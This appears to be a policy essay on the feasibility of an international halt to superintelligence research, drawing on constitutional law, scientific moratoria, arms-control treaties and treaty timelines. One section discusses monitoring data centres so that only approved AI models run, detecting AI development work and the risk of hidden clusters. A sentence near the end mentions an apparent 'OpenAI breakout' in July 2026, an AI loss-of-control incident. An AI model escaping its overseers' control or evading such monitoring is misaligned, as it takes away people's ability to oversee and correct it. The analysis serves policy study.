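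Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", even when a private citizen works it out without government files. In 1979 the government invoked the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional, as Scher and colleagues note.

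Governments could also use patent law to restrict AI research. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows agencies to forbid an inventor to publish or use an invention, and they have issued hundreds of such secrecy orders on cryptography. But the orders apply to patent applications, so an AI researcher can avoid them by putting a paper online without applying for a patent.

It is less clear whether computer code counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, an academic who had written an encryption program, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish it. He won in the district court and again in May 1999 before a panel of appeal judges. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*). But that September Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's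 opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Mark and Scher conclude that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

The Supreme Court may soon have to decide whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of being expressive. Defense Distributed (2026), a company that distributes files for 3D-printing guns, raised the question in a petition after another appeals court ruled against it in February 2026. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could stop a company from releasing a model more easily than it could stop a professor from publishing the method behind it.

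A ban on experiments would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on publication, because it restricts what people do with chips. The United States could therefore legally enforce much of Article VIII while ideas continued to spread, including to countries that had not joined the treaty.

Other constitutions protect research more directly but allow limits. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, but human cloning has been a crime there since 1991. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint but permits proportionate restrictions. China's constitution also mentions freedom of research, but Chinese courts don't overturn laws on constitutional grounds. The Chinese government might reasonably question whether the United States could keep a promise to ban research if the ban were challenged in court.

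### When scientists have held back

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a treaty. In 1940, physicists encouraged by Leo Szilard began withholding results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Mark and Scher describe one unpublished finding, that graphite works well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties incorrectly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. The secrecy may well have slowed Germany down, but its purpose was to keep Germany from getting the bomb first, and the Americans went on to build it.

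The best-known moratorium began in July 1974, when a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. Seven months later, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety guidelines that still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its grants.

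Asilomar shows that researchers can stop work much faster than governments can ratify a treaty. But the biologists expected to resume soon, most depended on public grants, and few companies had money at stake. AI companies don't need grants, and their investors expect them to continue.

Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for longer. Since scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries have banned the procedure in humans, and there has been no verified case of a cloned child. The United Nations tried to negotiate a binding treaty, but governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and it settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. National laws and public disgust seem to have been enough, partly because the procedure is dangerous and few people want a clone, far fewer than want better AI.

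The rule against editing the genes of future children was weaker. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public. Most scientists condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and the norm survived. A ban on ASI research might not survive a similar violation if the person who broke it published a method that anyone could copy.

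Biologists are now trying to act earlier. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, because immune systems might not recognise them. Some of the 38 had worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away, so nobody had to give up a working product. AI researchers could have made a similar choice much more easily ten years ago than today.

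### When AI systems do the research

AI companies already use their own models to speed up research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of this research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Limits on chips would then also limit the number of researchers, because many or all of them would be programs running on those chips. Inspectors could require monitored data centres to run only approved models, or use software to detect work on AI development. Scher adds that intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

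A ban on AI research would be hard to enforce on chips that nobody monitors. If AI does the research, fewer people would be able to expose a secret project. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of just a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and MIRI's revised limit allows an undeclared cluster 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold any one of them.

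A hidden group of AI researchers would be most dangerous if it could keep accelerating without more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this possibility with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. For progress to keep speeding up, AI has to take over more research tasks and get more work out of each chip. Each time total research effort doubles, the amount of AI labour and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research must both more than double. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings for AI labour, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 doublings for the ceiling.

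Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The yearly rate of efficiency improvement, on which published estimates disagree widely, accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. A small hidden cluster would have few to spare for either, so its progress is presumably less likely to keep accelerating.

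Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. That would have been easier before companies trained today's coding agents. Barnett thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse the release of a model's weights if the model could automate AI research. After such a release, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that could run the model.

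## What arms-control treaties and other bans show

Rival governments have sometimes destroyed modern weapons, let enemy officers live beside their missile factories, and closed profitable chemical plants, but more often they have kept arming. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call arms control "the exception, rather than the rule" when states compete to build weapons, so a treaty on AI would have to be one of the exceptions.

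### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often stay equally strong for less money by agreeing to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse the inspections such an agreement would need, because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to win a war. The paper considers the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a government could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

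In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. In each period, a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. Success would bring the cheat a gain of G over being punished. Success or detection would also end the agreement, which is worth at most S to the cheat. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, cheating doesn't pay as long as

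[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of secret work costs 1 unit, has a 10 per cent chance of success and puts benefits of 10 units at risk. To deter the work, the chance of detection has to be at least 44 per cent if success is worth 60 units, and at least 89 per cent if it is worth 100.

The formula gives a minimum level of monitoring, but there is also a maximum. Above it, the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit what it has seen, than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

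For ASI, the result depends largely on what leaders believe. If they expect ASI to bring them lasting dominance, G is enormous, so monitoring must be nearly perfect. If they expect it to kill them, G is negative and they would hardly need inspectors. Trouble is most likely when one government expects dominance and its rival can't tell.

Iraq shows what can happen when verifying disarmament requires more access than a state can safely allow. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. Inspectors could have confirmed this, but only by searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning staff of the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. He obstructed visits to those sites, American officials took this as a sign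 of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

### Where AI chips and AI research fall

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of this problem depends on two properties of a technology: how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines something found everywhere will learn about much else.

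Arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military uses look like its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons have been in it since the 1970s, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

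Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone. They call the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, "fundamentally flawed" for general-purpose models, because inspectors would need access to algorithms and training data. They would prefer the leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

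Their argument is strongest against a treaty that forbids military AI but permits civilian AI. A halt to ASI would forbid both, so inspectors wouldn't have to determine what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option from the years between the world wars. The great powers could not agree on limits for land and air forces, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. They could have banned all motor vehicles and perhaps relied on spies to check compliance, but they would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries. A halt to AI chip production would likewise spare inspectors from having to separate military from civilian uses, but countries would have to give up new chips for civilian use.

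The table applies the two scales to earlier technologies and to three possible AI restrictions.

| Technology | Can outsiders distinguish forbidden from permitted activity? | Widely used? | What states achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | No | Limits checked by satellite |
| Nuclear fuel production | Not without going inside | No | Limits checked by inspectors |
| Battleships | Yes | Ships are | Limits checked by spies |
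| Satellites since the 1970s | No | Yes | No ban on anti-satellite weapons |
| AI chip production | Mostly | Yes | – |
| AI training above a cap | Only from inside, for most sites | Yes | – |
| AI research | Often not even from inside | Yes | – |

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places large AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology because they are visible but do secret and ordinary work on the same machines. Daley also warns that better monitoring can make a deal harder. Software that detects a forbidden training run in a data centre's records may also reveal a company's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power, so the inspected government hands over less.

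Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two nuclear bans applies well to AI chips and research. A ban on producing the material for bombs would cover a few large, slow plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons would cover small, quick work that engineers could disguise as testing ordinary explosives, and inspectors would have to visit many military bases to check for it. Chip factories resemble the plants, and AI research resembles the weapons work.

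### Battleships and the Baruch Plan

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. The Americans had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 ships, some of them unfinished. The peace settlement already placed stricter limits on Germany, and the Soviet Union did not take part.

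The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of one. Spies could miss a ship slightly over the tonnage limit, and Japan and Italy did build cruisers that exceeded it. But the restrictions on battleships largely held until Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

Navies meanwhile spent their money on other ships. The treaty allowed Japan to turn two hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Attempts to limit armies and air forces failed, partly because Britain did not want inspectors to discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described its shortage of supplies.

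The Baruch Plan of 1946 was much more ambitious. The United States, which had about nine atomic bombs and the only factories for them, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

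The MIRI draft avoids the dispute over vetoes by giving the United States and China one each. Negotiators would still have to agree on whether inspections or the halt comes first, because the country that is ahead will want inspections before it stops, and the other will suspect its rival of using the delay to finish developing its AI.

### Nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has about 190 members. It lets five of them keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and the others promise not to acquire any. Most of the others had none to give up, although South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today.

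*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its board has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In the case most relevant to AI, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the 1991 Gulf War while Iraq secretly enriched uranium elsewhere. The IAEA then wrote a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

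Vaynman and Volpe think governments could accept all this because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but the inspectors would have learned very little about the German army from visiting a reactor. Inspectors at a large AI data centre might learn a lot about a country's armed forces.

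Uranium is also easier to inspect than computing. Inspectors can measure how enriched it is, and weapons need much more highly enriched uranium than power stations do. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces, so a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other.

### Missile treaties and their collapse

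American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to reconnaissance satellites, which by then made it possible to count missile silos without the other side's permission.

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set narrower inspection rights, under which each country could continuously monitor one of the other's factories. Thirty Americans lived beside a plant at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A sensor showed whether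 a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* notes that the treaty also provided for 18 inspections a year and two data exchanges. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of American support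 for Ukraine.

The limits themselves held fairly well even then. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites American findings that Russia did not exceed them on a large scale, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. American agencies concluded this without inspections, using their own satellites and other intelligence.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the Kyiv Independent reports that he later refused to prolong what he called a "badly negotiated deal". His officials want China included, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. If the United States and Russia loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the Federation of American Scientists considers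 this highly unlikely. The federation also thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon, and proposes that the three countries monitor one another's forces with satellites instead.

Countries have backed out of other agreements too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe as already abandoned. Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban in 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines because they fear a Russian attack. They had generally complied with the ban, and they left it legally.

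There are small signs of movement. Before a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Their leaders then promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But a day later, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds for formal talks on nuclear arms control.

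Egel and Vaynman argued in War on the Rocks in 2021 that states have agreed to arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. The 1972 agreement, reached during the Vietnam War, supports this. But an AI treaty negotiated now would require the United States and China to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable buildings, and the nuclear powers no longer allow such visits even for missiles.

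### Germs and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members, now nearly 190 states, to make or keep biological weapons. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

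Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, which were made worse because biotechnology equipment has both peaceful and military uses. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. The convention is the most worrying precedent for a research ban because a large state hid the work of thousands of scientists for well over a decade, and the best evidence against it came from an accident and a defector.

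The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did much better. It has 193 members; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all of their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, who also visit ordinary chemical plants. Before the pandemic they made 241 of these visits a year.

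Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and went on to use sarin and chlorine against its own people. Poisoners linked to the Russian state used a nerve agent in England in 2018. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member ever has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that governments avoid accusing a violator that has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger AI inspections. The MIRI draft, by contrast, allows short-notice inspections only if both the United States and China agree.

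They also expect AI inspectors to be harder to recruit than nuclear or chemical inspectors, and AI inspection rules to become outdated faster. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 1997 rules for chemical inspections still mostly work, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

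The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for phasing out a commercial product. Industry was making about a million tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) a year for refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the gases were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Governments first agreed to halve production, then to end it. Rich countries stopped almost entirely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

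Governments report their own production of banned gases, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. A hidden data centre gives off heat, but a distant observer cannot work out from its emissions what it has been computing.

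CFC manufacturers also had other products to sell. CFCs brought DuPont, the largest producer, about $600 million a year, roughly 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was developing replacements. Customers wanted refrigeration and didn't care which gas provided it. By contrast, AI chips provide most of Nvidia's revenue, and nobody has a replacement that would give customers more computing power without the risk.

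### Production bans and other limits

The treaties that come up in arguments about AI restrict very different things.

| Agreement | What it stops or stopped | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical and biological weapons in war | Making and storing them |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests and making bombs |
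| New START, 2010 | Deploying strategic warheads and launchers above set numbers | Replacing old missiles with new ones |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Starting most new battleships for ten years | Submarines, merchant ships and many cruisers |
| NPT, 1968 | Making nuclear weapons, outside five states | Reactors and uranium enrichment |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Making, testing or keeping ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
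| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making or keeping biological weapons | Vaccines and defensive research |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Nearly all of the chemical industry |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making CFCs and similar gases, with small exceptions | Products that use other gases |

A cap on training runs most resembles a limit on weapons testing, because both forbid an activity but let people keep the equipment. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. The two governments then banned only the tests they could detect from outside. AI negotiators might similarly cap only very large training runs.

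A halt to chip production is more like the bans in the lower half of the table, but those bans mostly covered weapons and left the civilian industry running. Even a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for bombs, which would affect few businesses, has been discussed since the 1990s without serious negotiations.

No treaty has stopped a commercially valuable general-purpose technology while it was still expanding. The ban on CFCs comes closest, but CFCs were a family of chemicals with limited uses. Aviation was a real test. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, France proposed putting civil aircraft under international control so that nobody could turn airliners into bombers. The conference failed, and airlines and air forces kept growing.

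The lack of a precedent should considerably lower estimates of the chance that governments will agree to a halt within five years. It doesn't prove that a halt is impossible, since before 1987 there was also no precedent for stationing inspectors at a rival's missile factory.

### What advocates and sceptics take from the record

Advocates draw mostly on the history of inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than nuclear verification that states have already managed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centres and finds precedents in other fields. One precedent, an American programme that checks how foreign buyers use exported weapons,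 could serve as a model for tracking chips. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* stresses that the Americans at Votkinsk X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, so the treaty could work between governments that didn't trust each other.

Sceptics argue that states gave up weapons they could do without. Battleships were already losing their importance to aircraft. The United States renounced biological weapons three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that Russia and China don't share the American interest in stability because they want to overturn the existing order. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best evidence for the charge that some governments sign treaties in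 order to cheat.

The INF Treaty fits the sceptical account less well. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20 missiles, modern weapons it had begun deploying only in 1976, largely to get rid of American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Governments will sometimes give up something they value if a rival gives up something they fear. Advocates want the United States and China to make that kind of bargain over ASI.

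Still, the sceptics better explain which treaties succeed. Inspectors have solved harder problems than counting chips in a declared building, but only after governments had decided they could do without what they were banning. The MIRI draft is more realistic in this respect than a production halt, because it lets monitored chip factories stay open.

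## How long an agreement would take

Governments need time to negotiate a treaty, approve it at home and carry it out. Six well-known arms-control and environmental treaties took between two and seventeen years from the start of serious talks to entry into force. Some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research by about 2028. A halt could come before then only if governments moved faster than they did for any of the six treaties.

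### Seven treaties, timed

| Treaty | Serious talks began | Signed | In force | Talks to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban | May 1955 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 8 years 3 months | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | August 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 2 years 11 months | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months |
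| INF missile treaty | November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 years | 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Comprehensive test ban | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Never | 2 years 8 months | – |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | 3 December 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 14 months | 15 months |

The starting dates involve some judgement. For example, the table counts the NPT from the first American draft, although the UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961. The six treaties that entered into force took a median of about five and a half years in total. If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and the whole process took that long, the treaty would take effect in mid-2032, just after the near term ends.

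The Montreal Protocol was quick partly because governments had already signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Negotiators then mostly had to agree on which gases to cut and by how much. To take effect, the protocol needed only eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those gases.

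In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return in fourteen months and sign a complete ban on landmines. The ban was quick to agree because its text was simple and provided for no standing inspectorate, and because the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A halt to AI could not follow the same route because it would not work without those three countries.

Even a treaty between two countries can take years to negotiate. Only the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF treaty, but the Soviet delegation walked out for sixteen months when American missiles arrived in Europe. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for one on missile defence, and nine months later he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with detailed inspection rules. The START treaty on long-range weapons, between the same two countries,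 took nine years of intermittent talks.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how an entry-into-force rule can stop a treaty from taking effect. It requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The limited test ban of 1963 needed only three ratifications. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country with a large data centre could easily be blocked in the same way.

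The MIRI draft would put two governments in charge, which should save time. But its inspection rules are at least as complicated as those in the INF treaty, and it leaves several definitions and monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written. The NPT also left inspection details for later, and the standard inspection agreement wasn't ready until 1971, the year after the treaty took effect.

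### From the missile crisis to the test ban

The limited test ban was in force less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, stress that the two superpowers negotiated it only months after stepping back from nuclear war. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the crisis convinced both Kennedy and Khrushchev that they had come dangerously close to nuclear war, and they resumed discussing a test ban in private letters.

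In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks on a nuclear test ban. The negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts. They could work that fast because they left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after almost three weeks of debate.

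So the two leaders took eight and a half months to start negotiations, and their governments did everything else in under three months. They could also build on years of earlier talks, which the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* traces back to May 1955. It attributes the delay in reaching agreement to technical problems of verification, deep differences over security and swings in East–West relations.

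An AI disaster might resemble a nuclear test accident in 1954 more than the missile crisis. That March, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost double the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on a test ban began fourteen months later and took eight years to produce a treaty. In the meantime, the two superpowers informally suspended testing in November 1958. In July 1961, a Gallup poll found Americans in favour of testing by two to one. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September and carried out 31 tests in three months.

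The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, who could sign a treaty, and each could see that the other was frightened. An AI accident in one country might frighten only that country's government. It might also look like a rival's attack, and investigators could need months to establish the cause. A disaster that both governments recognised as a loss of control would be more likely to push them towards a treaty, as the missile crisis did. The OpenAI breakout in July 2026 was apparently too small to have that effect.

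Syria is a more recent example of how quickly governments can act in a crisis. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and inspectors arrived on 1 October, less than six weeks after the attack. But Syria was a weak state threatened with American air strikes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention and its trained inspectors already existed, while nobody has trained inspectors for AI data centres.

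A crisis may therefore greatly speed up a treaty if officials have already prepared one. Otherwise, governments will probably settle for something like the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, quickly banning what they can check and leaving out the rest. For AI, that might mean capping only the largest training runs.

### Faster legal routes

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The president can avoid this rule by asking both houses of Congress for a simple majority, though the chance of success then depends on who controls Congress. President Nixon did this with the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, and it entered into force a little over four months after signature.

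The president can also make some agreements alone, but a 1961 law forbids the president to restrict American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether a data centre counts as an armament. The president would also need legal authority to shut one down. The Supreme Court overturned President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills within two months because no statute allowed it. Export controls are easier because existing laws already give officials wide powers over chip sales.

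China's approval would probably take less time. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and usually meets every two months.

Provisional application can last for weeks or decades. Syria provisionally applied the Chemical Weapons Convention for the month before its membership took effect, and governments applied the main world trade agreement provisionally from 1948 until the 1990s. A government can usually stop by announcing that it no longer intends to join the treaty. An American president could provisionally apply only the parts of a treaty that existing law allows.

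Political commitments are the quickest agreements to make because they are not legally binding. On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals. A later government can also abandon such a commitment, as President Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after it was concluded.

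The UN Security Council can bind every member state without ratification. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. A binding resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If Washington and Beijing agreed, a resolution could extend their agreement to some 190 other countries at once, but it couldn't settle a dispute between them. Those countries would still have to pass and enforce laws, which many have been slow to do under a 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

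These routes can be combined. A joint announcement could start a freeze within days, a treaty could apply provisionally once signed, and Congress could vote afterwards. But the early measures would be the easiest to abandon, and they would be in force when trust between the governments was lowest.

### How soon AI might automate AI research

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) comes from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. It covers a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest of its methods starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every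 five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The forecasters also find that progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in their original scenario. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors is more cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

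The case for short timelines got stronger in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it.

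METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

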